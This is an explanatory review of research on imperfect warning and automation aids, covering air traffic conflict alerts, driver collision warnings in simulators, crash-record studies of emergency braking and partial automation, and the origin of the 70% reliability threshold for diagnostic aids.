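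Overall, 47% of the alerts were false. But controllers at facilities with a higher share of false alerts were no less likely to respond to true alerts, and responded no more slowly. Those facilities also did not have more losses of separation. Controllers had often acted before the alert came, which suggests that they found conflicts from the radar picture and did not depend on the alert.

That habit may explain why the false alerts did so little harm. In the drone simulation with eye tracking, pilots who were busy with the camera had to leave that task to check an alert, and many did so too late. A controller who has already noticed two converging aircraft can recognize a true alert about them at once. The same habit means that the alert helps only with the occasional conflict the controller has overlooked, and comparing facilities that all have the alert cannot show how many of those it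 catches.

The comparison between facilities is also fairly weak evidence that false alerts are harmless. It covered only five facilities, which may have differed in traffic, airspace and staff experience as well as in false alert rates. A facility with complicated traffic might have both more false alerts and more watchful controllers, which would hide a cry-wolf effect. Still, the records are of professionals doing their normal work, and they show no sign of the severe loss of performance that Dixon and colleagues found in students.

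Some real systems are far worse than those five. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) reviews short-term conflict alerts, a similar last-minute warning, from a system that covers upper airspace in West Africa. The controllers received 315 alerts over eleven months, nearly one a day on average, and experts judged 313 of them to be false. (The paper gives this as 99.9%, but 313 of 315 is 99.4%.)

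With so few true alerts, controllers have little reason to expect the next one to be real and little practice in responding when it is. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* also warns that if the conflict alert sounds the same as the warnings for low altitude or restricted airspace, controllers who learn to disregard it may disregard the others too. The count of false alerts does not show whether this happened, but a separate sound for the conflict alert would let controllers tell at once which warning they were hearing, so a very poor alarm would be less likely to weaken their response to better ones.

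## Collision warnings in driving experiments

Drivers, like air traffic controllers, can see the traffic for themselves, so they could usually notice a hazard without a collision warning. The warning helps mainly when they are looking elsewhere. A headway warning sounds when a driver follows the car in front too closely, and a forward collision warning sounds when the driver must brake soon to avoid hitting it. Both use a sensor such as radar to track the car in front and leave the steering and braking to the driver, unlike automatic braking systems.

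### When the warning sounds

Headway is usually a time rather than a distance:

headway = distance to the car in front / own speed

At 55 mph, a driver 49 meters behind another car has a headway of two seconds. Smith and Zhang (2004) explain in *SAfety VEhicles using adaptive Interface Technology (Task 9)*, a literature review for the US government, that two cars moving at the same speed and braking equally hard need the same distance to stop. The driver behind can therefore avoid a collision by starting to brake within the headway time, here two seconds. Most US driver licensing authorities recommend a headway of at least two seconds.

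Headway ignores the speed of the car in front, however, so it is a poor guide for a driver approaching a stationary queue. A forward collision warning therefore estimates how much road the driver needs to stop. Lee, McGehee and colleagues (2002), in *Driver distraction, warning algorithm parameters, and driver response to imminent rear-end collisions*, tested one such algorithm for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency. When the car in front is stationary, its formula is

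warning distance = v² / 2d + 1.5v + 2 meters

Here v is the driver's speed in meters per second, d is the assumed braking rate, 1.5 seconds is the assumed reaction time, and the last two meters are a safety margin. If the designer assumes hard braking at 0.75 g (three-quarters of the acceleration due to gravity), a driver going 55 mph gets the warning 80 meters away, or 3.3 seconds before impact. If the designer assumes gentler braking at 0.40 g, the warning comes at 116 meters, or 4.7 seconds before impact.

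A warning 4.7 seconds before a potential collision gives a distracted driver 1.4 seconds more to react than one at 3.3 seconds, but it also sounds far more often when the driver doesn't need it. Smith and Zhang cite research in which drivers tended to start braking about four seconds before they would have hit the car in front. At 4.7 seconds, many attentive drivers are about to brake, and the software cannot distinguish them from drivers who have not seen the traffic ahead. At 3.3 seconds, most attentive drivers are already braking, but a distracted driver may have too little time left. Smith and Zhang estimate that at least 77% of urgent collision alerts are nuisance alerts.

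Fewer alerts also mean less protection. A report published by NHTSA describes tests of several warning algorithms on data from everyday driving. The algorithms seemed to alert more often than drivers would accept, but the one with the fewest alerts would have helped only about 20 to 25% of drivers avoid collisions like those tested, assuming they braked at 0.5 g in response.

One compromise is to show a visual caution early and add a sound only when the danger is urgent. Smith and Zhang argue that the early stage also lets drivers see the system respond correctly, which they rarely see if it gives only urgent alerts. In a simulator experiment they describe, drivers reacted faster with a multi-stage visual warning than with a single-stage one. In Wickens and Colcombe's traffic experiments, however, an intermediate warning gave pilots no general benefit.

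### Warnings about following too closely

*Effects of an in-vehicle collision avoidance warning system* (Ben-Yaacov, Maltz and Shinar, 2002) found that drivers tend to overestimate their headway, and so follow more closely than they realize. After a fairly short time with an imperfect warning, the drivers kept longer headways and continued to do so for at least six months.

Unlike the aids in the earlier experiments, this one improved the drivers' own judgment. The accounting rule treats manual accuracy as fixed, but a warning that teaches drivers raises it. If researchers tested the same drivers first with the warning and then without it, they might find little difference and wrongly conclude that the warning did nothing. A few wrong alerts probably don't prevent this learning, since a driver who consistently mistakes short gaps for safe ones can still learn from many correct alerts.

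*Imperfect in-vehicle collision avoidance warning systems can aid drivers* (Maltz and Shinar, 2004) reports a larger experiment, which tested 135 licensed drivers in a simulator. It compared 120 drivers who received alerts when their headway fell below two seconds with 15 who received none. The alerts were sounds, visual signals or combinations of the two. Maltz and Shinar varied the system's reliability by adding false alarms and by leaving out alerts when drivers were too close.

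Drivers with the warning kept longer headways and spent less time at headways below two seconds. Frequent missed alerts made no significant difference, but frequent false alarms led drivers to slow down unnecessarily. Drivers could mostly tell false alerts from true ones, and they relied least on the combined sound and visual alerts. Their opinions of the system were mixed.

Misses may have done little harm because headway changes gradually. A driver who drifts too close without an alert can still notice the gap and correct it a few seconds later. Misses matter more when the danger develops quickly. Abe, Itoh and Tanaka (2002) found that missing alarms delayed drivers' recognition of hazardous situations, while false alarms slowed braking. Both reduced drivers' trust, but missing alarms reduced it more.

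Measuring success by headway favors warnings that give false alarms. A driver who slows down after a false alarm drops further back, so the average headway gets longer. Even a device that beeped at random could improve this score if drivers slowed down whenever they heard it. Headway doesn't measure the delay, the annoyance or any risk from a car close behind.

Longer headways also prevent only some collisions. Smith and Zhang cite an estimate that in 75% of rear-end crashes, the second driver was not steadily following the first beforehand. Another estimate is that in about 29%, the car in front was already stationary when the other driver came up behind it, which can happen even to a driver who keeps a two-second headway when following other cars.

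The small control group makes the size of the benefit uncertain. With 120 drivers given the warning and 15 without it, a 95% confidence interval for the difference extends about half a standard deviation either way, as it would with 27 drivers in each group. Testing more drivers with the warning would have narrowed the interval only slightly.

#### When the driver is distracted

Distracted drivers have the most to gain from a warning but may also be tempted to depend on it. In *Imperfect in-vehicle collision avoidance warning systems can aid distracted drivers*, Maltz and Shinar (2007) had 43 people drive a simulator while doing a visual and mental task. Drivers with a less reliable system responded to its alarms by increasing their headway. Drivers with more reliable systems came to rely on them too much and kept shorter headways.

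This resembles the result in the engine-monitoring experiments, where people with the most reliable alarms looked at the gauges less. But in those experiments overall performance was at least as good with the better alarms as with the poorer ones, while here the better warning went with worse performance on the main measure. Drivers who trusted the warning may have relied on it to know when they were too close, and so stayed near the limit. Alternatively, the less reliable system may have made drivers slow down more often because it gave more alerts. In that case, some of its advantage would come from how the experiment measured safety. Only the first explanation is a reason for concern about good warnings.

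### Accurate warnings before a rear-end collision

Lee and colleagues counted collisions instead of measuring headway. They tested 120 drivers in a simulator with a real car body on a moving platform. To keep the drivers from expecting an emergency, the researchers told them they were judging the simulator's realism. Occasionally, a voice asked the driver to press a button near the rearview mirror and count how often the digit four appeared in a rapid series of numbers. Twice, once at 35 mph and once at 55 mph, pressing the button also made the car in front brake to a stop. Other traffic made that car hard to steer around.

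A third of the drivers had an early warning (based on braking at 0.40 g), a third had a late one (based on 0.75 g), and a third had none. The last row of the table shows how many responses were in the slowest group, in which drivers took an average of three seconds to release the accelerator.

| | Early warning | Late warning | No warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning after the front car began braking | 0.15 s | 1.34 s | – |
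| Time to release the accelerator | 1.35 s | 2.10 s | 2.21 s |
| Situations that ended in a collision | 8.8% | 22.5% | 45.5% |
| Average impact speed, with avoided collisions as zero | 0.88 m/s | 1.68 m/s | 4.74 m/s |
| Very late responses | 3 of 79 | 7 of 80 | 24 of 77 |

The late warning halved the collision rate but did not significantly change the average time to release the accelerator. The last row suggests that this was because the warning prevented most very late responses, 85% of which ended in a collision. It made little difference to drivers who were about to react anyway, but it alerted some who would otherwise have looked up far too late.

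Both warnings worked only by getting drivers to release the accelerator. Drivers did not then move to the brake faster or brake harder, and those who had released the accelerator early could brake more gradually. In another experiment, making the warning 10 decibels louder or quieter had no systematic effect. Lee and colleagues conclude that the warning helps by returning drivers' attention to the road, and that drivers then respond to what is there.

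They also suspected that some drivers distrusted the warning, because in 46 cases drivers responded late or very late despite receiving it. But 36 of these cases involved the late warning. In the larger of the two groups, drivers released the accelerator about 2.3 seconds after the front car began braking, which is only about a second after a typical late warning. Many of these drivers were probably responding promptly to a warning that came too late.

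According to the report, the early warning reduced the severity of collisions by 96.5% and the late one by 87.5%, assuming that severity is proportional to kinetic energy. These figures seem too high. They match the reductions obtained by squaring the average impact speeds in the table, which count each avoided collision as zero. Dividing those averages by the collision rates gives the average speed of the collisions that happened, which was about 10.0 m/s with the early warning, 7.5 m/s with the late one and 10.4 m/s with none. On that basis, total energy fell by roughly 82% with the early warning and 75% with the late one. The early warning prevented most collisions, but the few that remained were about as fast as those without a warning.

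#### Attentive drivers

A second experiment tested 20 drivers without the number task, using only the early warning and the less severe of the two braking situations. Drivers collided in 14.2% of situations without a warning and 0.7% with one. For distracted drivers in the same situations, the rates were 37.9% and 2.1%. Each figure comes from only ten drivers with two situations each, so 14.2% is about three collisions.

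The warning reduced collisions most in the first emergency, when drivers were not expecting one. When Lee and colleagues combined the attentive and distracted drivers, those without a warning collided in 46% of first emergencies but only 6% of second ones. With a warning, the rates were 3.1% and zero. Drivers on the road seldom get to practice for an emergency, so the first one is the better guide to the warning's benefit, and averaging the two understates it.

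#### How many emergencies the warning could miss

The warnings in these experiments were always accurate, so the results show the gain when a warning is right but not the loss when it is wrong. The accounting rule can still set a limit on the loss from misses. In the first experiment, distracted drivers avoided a collision in 54.5% of situations without a warning and 91.2% with the early one, a gain of 36.7 percentage points. Suppose that drivers came to depend on the warning so heavily that they crashed every time it missed an emergency. The break-even hit rate would then be

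54.5 / (36.7 + 54.5) = 60%

The same calculation gives 86% for the attentive drivers in the second experiment, because they have less to gain from the warning and more to lose. Real drivers would presumably avoid some of the collisions that the warning missed, which would lower both figures. But the calculation also assumes that drivers would respond to a true warning just as well after hearing many false ones.

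### False alarms and unnecessary warnings

That assumption may depend on whether drivers can see why a warning sounded. Lees and Lee (2007), in *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response to imperfect collision warning systems*, distinguish two kinds of warning that most research counts together as false alarms. An unnecessary warning has a visible cause, such as a truck drifting toward the driver's lane, but the driver doesn't need the help. A false alarm, as they use the term, seems random because nothing on the road explains it.

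In a simulator, 64 drivers followed a city street at 35 mph for about 27 minutes. They were split into four groups of 16, three with a collision warning system and one without. Half of each group also searched for phrases on a touch screen. Every driver met the same 17 events. Twelve looked slightly threatening but needed no response, such as a car slowing gently to turn right. In the other five, the driver had to brake or steer to avoid a collision. All three warning systems sounded for these five events. One also sounded for the twelve harmless events, and another also sounded twelve times at places 100 meters before or after them.

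| System | Alerts that were needed | Drivers braked after an unneeded alert | Average speed reduction | Trust, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 5 of 5 | – | – | 3.3 |
| Unnecessary warnings | 5 of 17 | 82% | 3.35 m/s | 3.8 |
| False alarms | 5 of 17 | 35% | 0.23 m/s | 2.5 |

Both imperfect systems had a positive predictive value of 29%, but drivers trusted the one with unnecessary warnings about as much as the accurate one, and trusted the one with false alarms significantly less.

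The difference also appeared in four of the five dangerous events, the ones in which drivers had time to watch the danger develop. Drivers who had received unnecessary warnings braked more often than any other group. They and the drivers with the accurate system also slowed down more than drivers with false alarms or no warning. Drivers who had received false alarms behaved much like those without a warning, braking less and steering more. Lees and Lee interpret the steering as a sign that these drivers had responded too late to avoid the danger by braking.

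Even so, distracted drivers with any of the three systems, including the one with false alarms, released the accelerator sooner than distracted drivers who had no warning. A warning that was usually wrong therefore still brought their attention back to the road, although it did not make them brake more.

Among attentive drivers, by contrast, those with no warnings or unnecessary warnings reacted faster than those with accurate warnings or false alarms. Lees and Lee suggest that drivers with the accurate system had begun to wait for its warnings, while those with false alarms had stopped complying. The slower reactions with the accurate system are the experiment's clearest sign that an aid can slow people down even when it makes no mistakes. However, with eight drivers in each combination of system and distraction, the experiment could reliably detect only large effects.

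Collisions were rare and spread fairly evenly across the groups, so the results do not show that any system prevented them. In the fifth dangerous event, a parked car pulled out suddenly, and neither the warnings nor the distraction significantly affected how drivers responded.

Practice could also partly explain the advantage of unnecessary warnings. The harmless events were milder versions of the dangerous ones, so drivers who received these warnings had already heard the alert and braked for a similar event many times. They also braked more for harmless events than the other groups did. Lees and Lee point out that the warnings may have made drivers better at recognizing danger or just more ready to brake for anything.

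#### Warnings for drivers who are already watching

*Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* (Song and Wolfe, 2026) found no benefit from a warning with false alarms, but its participants only had to watch for hazards. They were licensed drivers who watched short dashcam videos of real roads. In the first experiment, every video contained a hazard, and participants had to say whether it was on the left or the right. In the blocks with warnings, beeps accompanied 80% of the videos. People responded faster with the beeps, even when the beeps came a tenth of a second after the hazard began. The earliest beeps, half a second before the hazard, sped up responses most but reduced accuracy by about three percentage points.

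In the second experiment, half of the videos had no hazard, and the warning system could give false alarms as well as miss hazards. It was correct on 80% of the videos for one group of participants and 50% for another. Neither version significantly changed how quickly or accurately people detected real hazards.

Song and Wolfe attribute the difference mainly to false alarms and to hazards being less common in the second experiment. The result is evidence against a benefit for alert viewers, but it does not contradict Lees and Lee's finding that distracted drivers reacted faster with warnings. Song and Wolfe's participants located about 93% of the hazards correctly, which left little room for improvement, and they suggest that warnings may help more when people are distracted or the hazard is harder to see. The unreliable beeps did little harm, though accuracy fell slightly on videos without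 a hazard. The aid that Dixon and colleagues gave students, which produced false alarms, was more harmful.

### Why a poor warning may do less harm in a car

Drivers with a collision warning still have to watch the road to steer, and most of the relevant information is there. Participants in the 1993 engine-monitoring experiment, by contrast, could do their other tasks without looking at the gauges. Drivers can also quickly check whether an alarm is false by looking up, whereas Dixon and colleagues' students had to check a gauge that was hard to read.

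Responding to a false alarm also usually does little harm. *Influences of Vehicle Communication on Human Driving Reactions* describes a simulator experiment in which more than two-thirds of drivers took their foot off the accelerator after a false warning, but only about 6% braked. Easing off for a moment is much less harmful than shutting down a healthy engine, as the pilots in Aviation Today's account did.

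In *Can Collision Warning Systems Mitigate Distraction Due to In-Vehicle Devices?*, Lee, Ries and colleagues caution that drivers may pay less attention when they have a warning system, which could undermine the benefit measured in the study. Lees and Lee found no sign of this in their experiment, where drivers with a warning spent no more time on the touch screen than drivers without one. But half an hour may be too short for such habits to form.

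The simulators may also exaggerate the gain from warnings. In the experiments by Lee and colleagues, attentive drivers took about 2.2 seconds to brake without a warning. Smith and Zhang compare them with drivers on a real road who came over a hill and found a block of yellow foam in their lane. Half of those drivers braked within about one second. Smith and Zhang think the foam was easier to notice than a car slowing down, but they say the simulator may also have slowed drivers' reactions. If unaided drivers react faster on real roads, a warning would save less time there.

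Warnings are also far rarer on the road than in experiments. In Lees and Lee's study, drivers with an imperfect system heard about one alert per mile (17 in about 16 miles). In a field test they cite, drivers received about one per 100 miles. At that rate, false alarms are less of a nuisance, but drivers have fewer chances to learn what the warning means and may go years without one that prevents a collision.

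Headway alerts occur often enough in ordinary traffic for drivers to learn from them. Musicant and Botzer (2016) followed 26 drivers through their first two to three weeks with a collision warning app on their phones. The drivers slowed down when the app warned them, and they kept safer headways over time. But all of them used the app and knew they were sharing their trip data, so some of the improvement may have come from being observed.

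## Driver assistance on real roads

Crash records can show whether the gains from the simulators carry over to ordinary driving. They reflect the combined effect of the emergencies a system handles, the ones it misses, its false alarms, and any change in how carefully people drive. However, the equipment is not randomly assigned, and police reports seldom show what the system was doing at the time of the crash.

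The results differ greatly among three kinds of system. Some systems only warn the driver. Automatic emergency braking also applies the brakes when a collision is close and the driver has not reacted enough. Partial automation continuously steers and keeps a set distance from the car in front while the driver supervises. Unlike most of the aids in the earlier experiments, emergency braking and partial automation act as well as advise, but the driver is still responsible for the car.

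### How researchers compare the cars

The largest recent comparison is *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025), from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), through which carmakers and NHTSA share data. The study combines equipment records for 98 million vehicles with police crash reports from 16 states.

Police reports do not show how many miles each car covers, so PARTS compares two kinds of crash. Emergency braking should make a car less likely to hit the one in front but have little effect on how often another car hits it from behind. The number of cars hit from behind is therefore a rough measure of how much driving is done by cars with and without emergency braking.

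| | Hit the car in front | Hit from behind | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| With emergency braking | 115,248 | 364,432 | 0.316 |
| Without it | 467,649 | 618,350 | 0.756 |

The ratio is 58% lower for cars with emergency braking, but these cars are newer on average, and newer cars tend to crash less for other reasons. After adjusting for model year, the driver's age and sex, weather, speed limit and other factors, PARTS estimates the reduction at 49% (95% confidence interval 48% to 50%).

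The adjustments matter far more for systems that keep a car in its lane. The same simple calculation with PARTS's counts suggests that cars with lane departure warning and lane keeping assistance have 32% fewer crashes in which a single car runs off the road, but the adjusted estimate is 5%. A modest error in the adjustments could create or hide a 5% reduction, and the confidence interval (3% to 8%) accounts only for chance. The estimate for emergency braking is much more reliable, because the same error would still leave a large reduction.

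The method would exaggerate the benefit if cars with emergency braking stopped so abruptly that more of them got hit from behind. But counting crashes per mile, which avoids this problem, gives nearly the same result. Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system?*, did this for one model, the Nissan Rogue, on highways. Rogues with emergency braking hit the car in front 49% less often than Rogues without it, with a confidence interval of 29% to 64%. (The discussion in the paper gives 51%, apparently by mistaking the rate ratio of 0.51 for the reduction.)

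### Emergency braking

A follow-up study, PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), breaks the results down by the worst injury police recorded in each crash. The table shows how much each kind of equipment reduced the crashes it is meant to prevent, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Equipment | Crash type | All crashes | Moderate injury or worse | Serious injury or death |
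|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking | Hitting the car in front | 49.1% (48.5 to 49.7) | 55.3% (53.8 to 56.8) | 41.8% (36.2 to 46.9) |
| Emergency braking for pedestrians | Hitting a pedestrian or cyclist | 8.5% (3.6 to 13.2) | 7.9% (2.1 to 13.3) | 10.0% (1.5 to 17.8) |
| Lane departure warning only | Running off the road | 2% (−0.5 to 4.7) | 5% (−0.7 to 9.4) | Not significant |
| Warning and lane keeping | Running off the road | 5.3% (3.1 to 7.4) | 9.2% (5.1 to 13.2) | Not significant |
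| Warning, lane keeping and lane centering | Running off the road | 4.4% (1.3 to 7.4) | 10.6% (4.9 to 15.9) | 12% (0.9 to 21.2) |

(For pedestrians and cyclists, "all crashes" means those with at least a possible injury, because police reports miss many of the others.)

Emergency braking prevents only about half of the crashes it is meant to prevent. It helps less in the dark, in bad weather and on curves, and when the vehicle in front is a motorcycle, bus or truck. It also reduces the most serious crashes by less, which PARTS suggests may be because the systems cannot always cope with very high speeds and impaired drivers. The systems have improved, reducing the crashes they target by 46% in models from 2015 to 2017 and by 52% in models from 2021 to 2023.

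The University of Michigan Transportation Research Institute (UMTRI, 2026) used a similar method on about 12 million General Motors (GM) vehicles from model years 2020 to 2024. Emergency braking reduced rear-end crashes with injuries by 57%, close to the 55% that PARTS found. But braking for pedestrians reduced injury crashes by 35%, about four times the reduction in PARTS. The GM vehicles were newer on average, which may explain part of the gap. The 35% needs confirmation from other makes because UMTRI's summary gives no confidence intervals and GM was a partner in the research.

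Insurance claims give smaller figures for emergency braking because they include many kinds of crash that it cannot affect. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* (2026) describes an analysis of claims for Mazdas from 2015 to 2023 by the institute's sister organization, the Highway Loss Data Institute. Cars with emergency braking but none of the other bundled features had 13% fewer claims for damage to other people's property, and cars with the largest bundle had 39% fewer.

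No single added feature can be credited with the difference. The larger bundles came on newer cars, which also had better versions of the original emergency braking. One addition, automatic braking in reverse, prevents minor parking-lot collisions, which make up much of what insurers pay for but have little to do with safety on the road.

### Warnings without braking

These studies provide little evidence about forward collision warnings alone. Every car with emergency braking in PARTS's data also had a warning, so the 49% is the effect of both. Too few of the newer models had only the warning to estimate its effect separately. An earlier study by Cicchino (2017) did separate the two systems. Cars with only the warning hit the car in front 27% less often than cars without it, and cars with both systems did so 50% less often.

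Warnings also help on real roads, but less than in the simulator experiment by Lee and colleagues, where even the late warning halved collisions. On the road, sensors miss some hazards, and drivers can switch the warning off.

Lane departure warnings show no clear benefit. PARTS estimates that they reduce crashes by 2%, but the confidence interval includes zero, as does the interval for crashes with injuries. The intervals also suggest that any harm is small, since the one for all crashes allows an increase of at most half a percent. The warnings may do little because many drivers who run off the road are drunk, asleep or swerving to avoid something, and a beep may not help them, whereas lane keeping assistance can at least nudge the steering.

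A warning seems to help more when it tells drivers about something they can't easily see. UMTRI found 13% fewer lane-change crashes in cars with an alert for vehicles in or approaching the blind spot. Most of the laboratory aids didn't give people this kind of extra information.

#### Unnecessary warnings and switched-off systems

Almost all collision warnings on the road come when no crash is about to happen. In the field test that Lees and Lee cite, there was one warning per 100 miles, or 10,000 per million miles. US police record about two crashes of all kinds per million miles. Even if a warning could prevent every one of those crashes, more than 99.9% of warnings would have no crash to prevent.

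Some of these warnings may still have been needed, because a warning may help a driver avoid a near miss or a minor bump that nobody reports. Smith and Zhang's figure of at least 77% is probably a better guide to how often drivers feel they did not need an urgent alert.

Frequent unneeded alerts give drivers a reason to switch a system off, and many do switch off lane systems. Cicchino cites observations that only about half of drivers keep lane departure prevention (also called lane keeping assistance) on, even in cars that remember the setting from the previous trip. Rogue drivers had to turn it on for every trip, so even fewer probably used it.

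The PARTS data show only whether a car left the factory with a system, so the estimates include cars in which the system was off. They therefore better reflect the effect of installing a system than the effect of using it. If half of the drivers had switched off lane keeping assistance, for example, a 5% reduction across all equipped cars would mean about a 10% reduction for those who left it on, assuming that the two groups drive alike.

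### Partial automation

Two senior figures at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) gave different accounts of partial automation in 2026. In Motor1's *The IIHS Tells Us Which Driver Aids Actually Work*, Jessica Jermakian, who runs vehicle research there, says of adaptive cruise control and lane centering, "We don't see a benefit from that type of technology." Adaptive cruise control keeps the distance to the car in front, and lane centering steers. But the institute's president, David Harkey, says in WTOP News' *New driver-assist, self-driving tech promising, but complete safety data still years out* (2026) that partial automation can have a safety benefit. Both worry that it encourages distraction.

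The crash studies support Jermakian's statement if it means that nobody has demonstrated a benefit, but they are too weak to show that no benefit exists.

Cicchino used crash reports from 17 states to compare Rogues that had partial automation with Rogues that had only the emergency braking or lane departure prevention relevant to each type of crash. Partial automation is mainly for highways, and drivers rarely use it on slow local roads, so any benefit should be largely limited to highways. The table shows how much lower the crash rates were with partial automation, with 95% confidence intervals.

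| Crash type | Highways | Roads with limits of 35 mph or less |
|---|---|---|
| Hitting the car in front | 26% (0 to 45) | 43% (20 to 59) |
| Leaving the lane | 25% (0 to 44) | 31% (7 to 49) |

Cars with partial automation had these crashes about a quarter less often on highways. But the difference was at least as large on the slow roads, so something other than the automation probably contributed. Partial automation was optional, and the people who paid for it may drive more carefully. The difference in lane departures on highways was largest in the dark, so their cars may also have had better headlights.

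This check is not decisive, because Cicchino had each group's total mileage but not its mileage on each type of road. If people who bought partial automation did more of their driving on highways, they would have had fewer crashes on slow roads simply because they drove there less. Their highway crash rate would also look too high, because the calculation would divide the extra highway crashes by total miles. The slow-road result would then be spurious, and the true highway benefit would be larger than 26%. Cicchino mentions unequal highway driving as a limitation.

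BMWs with partial automation left their lane on highways 11% less often than BMWs with only lane departure prevention. The confidence interval runs from 32% less often to 17% more often, so the result is compatible with either a useful benefit or a moderate harm.

#### Insurance claims and better brakes

HLDI also found no additional benefit from partial automation in claims for the same Nissans and BMWs. IIHS notes that the claims do not show the type of road or whether the automation was running, so a benefit limited to highways could be hard to detect.

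Among BMWs, emergency braking was associated with 13% fewer property damage claims, and emergency braking plus adaptive cruise control with 25% fewer. The extra reduction may have come entirely from a difference in emergency braking, because Cicchino found that BMW put a better system in the cars with adaptive cruise control. That system used a camera as well as radar, and on some models it worked at all speeds instead of only up to 35 mph.

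#### Too few crashes to tell

GM's Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on mapped highways, while a camera checks that they are watching the road. In *Analysis of Field Effects Associated with the GM Super Cruise System*, Leslie, Kiefer and colleagues (2022) compared Cadillacs with Super Cruise to Cadillacs with the same crash avoidance features but no Super Cruise, which helps separate the effect of partial automation from that of emergency braking. They found no significant difference in crashes, but only 18 of the 276 crashes involved cars with Super Cruise.

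Leslie and colleagues also tried to find out whether Super Cruise had been on when crashes happened. GM identified eight relevant crashes on suitable roads, and the system had been on around the time of one of them. Owners used it for about 18% of their driving on those roads, so if it had no effect, one or two of the eight crashes would be expected to occur with it on. There would still be about a 20% chance that none would, so even zero crashes with the system on would not have demonstrated a benefit. Leslie and colleagues say that their result does not establish "no effect."

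Low use makes such studies harder still. Cicchino cites data showing that owners never used Super Cruise in 28% of the cars that had it. In the rest, it was on for an average of 40% of the miles on suitable roads. In a trial of Volvo's system, individual drivers' use ranged from 0.2% to 65% of their highway miles. If drivers used a system for only 18% of their highway miles and it halved the crash rate while it was on, the equipped cars would have about 9% fewer highway crashes, and detecting that difference would take far more than 18 crashes.

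Researchers could instead compare crash rates per mile with the system on and off, but drivers choose to use it mostly on highways, which have fewer crashes per mile than other roads, and less on curves, where running off the road is more likely. The automation would therefore look safer than it is. Cicchino reports that when Goodall (2024) adjusted Tesla's published crash rates for the amount of freeway driving, the gap between the rates with and without its Autopilot system shrank.

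Partial automation could prevent only a small share of all crashes, even if it were very effective. By Cicchino's figures, 6% of police-reported crashes in the US in 2021 were rear-end or unintended lane departure crashes on interstate highways. If drivers used partial automation for half of their interstate miles, it could prevent at most about 3% of all crashes, and emergency braking already prevents some of those.

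### Drivers who have to supervise

Experiments and field observations give more reason for concern than the crash records do. In a simulator study by de Waard and colleagues (1999), 20 people drove an ordinary car and also traveled in one controlled by an automated highway system. In the automated car, they either led a group of automated cars or followed others at a headway of 1 second or 0.25 seconds. At one point the system failed to detect a merging car, and the gap would shrink to 10 centimeters unless the driver took over the speed control.

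Only half of the 20 drivers took over, and with a sample that small, the true share could be anywhere from about 27% to 73%. Based on the drivers' heart rates and their own ratings, automated driving was less stimulating and took less mental effort than manual driving, which would make it easier to stop paying attention.

The experiment had no manual comparison for the failure, so it measures accuracy when the aid is wrong (b in the accounting rule) but not what the same people would have done when driving manually. Most drivers controlling their own speed would presumably slow down for a car merging just in front of them. If all of them would, the automation would have to prevent one equally serious incident for every two failures of this kind to do no worse than manual driving. The automated highway also gave drivers less to do than current systems, which tell them to keep watching and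 often monitor whether they do.

A 2017 simulator experiment compared semi-automated and manual driving in an emergency. People in the semi-automated car reacted later and less calmly than people driving manually, turning the wheel sharply to make up for the delay.

Cicchino cites several studies in which drivers on real roads looked away for longer and did other things more often when using partial automation than when driving manually. But other evidence favors partial automation. In *Results from a Large-Scale Telematic Field Study of a Level 2 System*, LeBlanc, Leslie and colleagues describe collecting data from thousands of customers' cars with Super Cruise. In a 2023 report that Cicchino summarizes, LeBlanc's team found that hard braking was less common with Super Cruise on than in manual driving under similar conditions.

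These findings are compatible. Automation that always keeps a safe distance will prevent many situations that would otherwise require hard braking, but it may also leave drivers less prepared for the rare situation it cannot handle. Counts of hard braking mostly measure the benefit, while staged failures in a simulator measure only the harm. Crash rates would reflect both, but there are still too few crashes to show which is larger.

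#### Why emergency braking is different

With emergency braking, the driver still steers and brakes as usual for almost the whole trip, and so has to watch the road rather than supervise the system. If the system misses a hazard, the driver is in much the same position as someone without it, so b stays close to m2 in the accounting rule. Since the system also prevents crashes when it works, it can improve safety even if it misses half of all emergencies. Its main drawback would be braking when there is no danger, which the accounting of missed emergencies leaves out.

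Automatic emergency braking also needs no quick response from the driver. A warning helps only if the driver hears it, understands it and brakes in time, but automatic brakes can slow the car while the driver is still looking at a phone. PARTS found no sign that emergency braking was less effective for distracted drivers. This is weak evidence, because police often cannot tell whether someone was distracted, but it fits how the system works.

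Partial automation takes over the tasks that keep a driver's eyes on the road, but depends on the driver to notice when it fails. Cicchino argues that emergency braking and lane departure prevention should therefore stay on while partial automation is running. They could catch some of the failures that an inattentive driver misses. But partial automation and emergency braking often rely on similar sensors, so if one fails to detect a hazard, such as a motorcycle or a truck, the other may miss it too.

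## How reliable must an aid be? The pooled studies

The best-known rule for how reliable an aid must be comes from *The benefits of imperfect diagnostic automation*, a 2007 review by Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon. It sets the minimum at about 70%, which implies that people with a less reliable aid would do better by hand. Researchers still plan experiments around this rule. For *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (2024), researchers gave people threat detectors that were 62% to 70% reliable, to study trust just below the point at which automation is supposed to become useful.

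### Where the 70% comes from

Wickens and Dixon collected experiments on imperfect aids that included a manual baseline and met their other conditions for a fair comparison, such as full access to the raw data. These experiments provided 35 comparisons between aided and manual performance. According to the review's abstract, the comparisons came from 20 studies, but Rein and colleagues, who reanalyzed the data for the FAA, count 16. Many studies supplied several comparisons because they tested more than one aid or also measured a concurrent task.

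Each comparison received a score based on statistical significance:

- +1 if people did significantly better with the aid than by hand
- 0 if there was no significant difference
- −1 if they did significantly worse
- +2 or −2 in a few studies that tested several levels of reliability. For example, if people did significantly worse with an 80% reliable aid than by hand, and significantly worse again with a 60% reliable one, the scores were −1 and −2.

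Wickens and Dixon then fitted a straight line to the scores. It crossed zero at a reliability of 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from 63% to 77%. Schuler (2024) reports in *Navigating Imperfect Automation* that reliability accounted for 41% of the variation in the scores. Wickens and Colcombe put the threshold at around 75%, and Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, put it at 70 to 75%.

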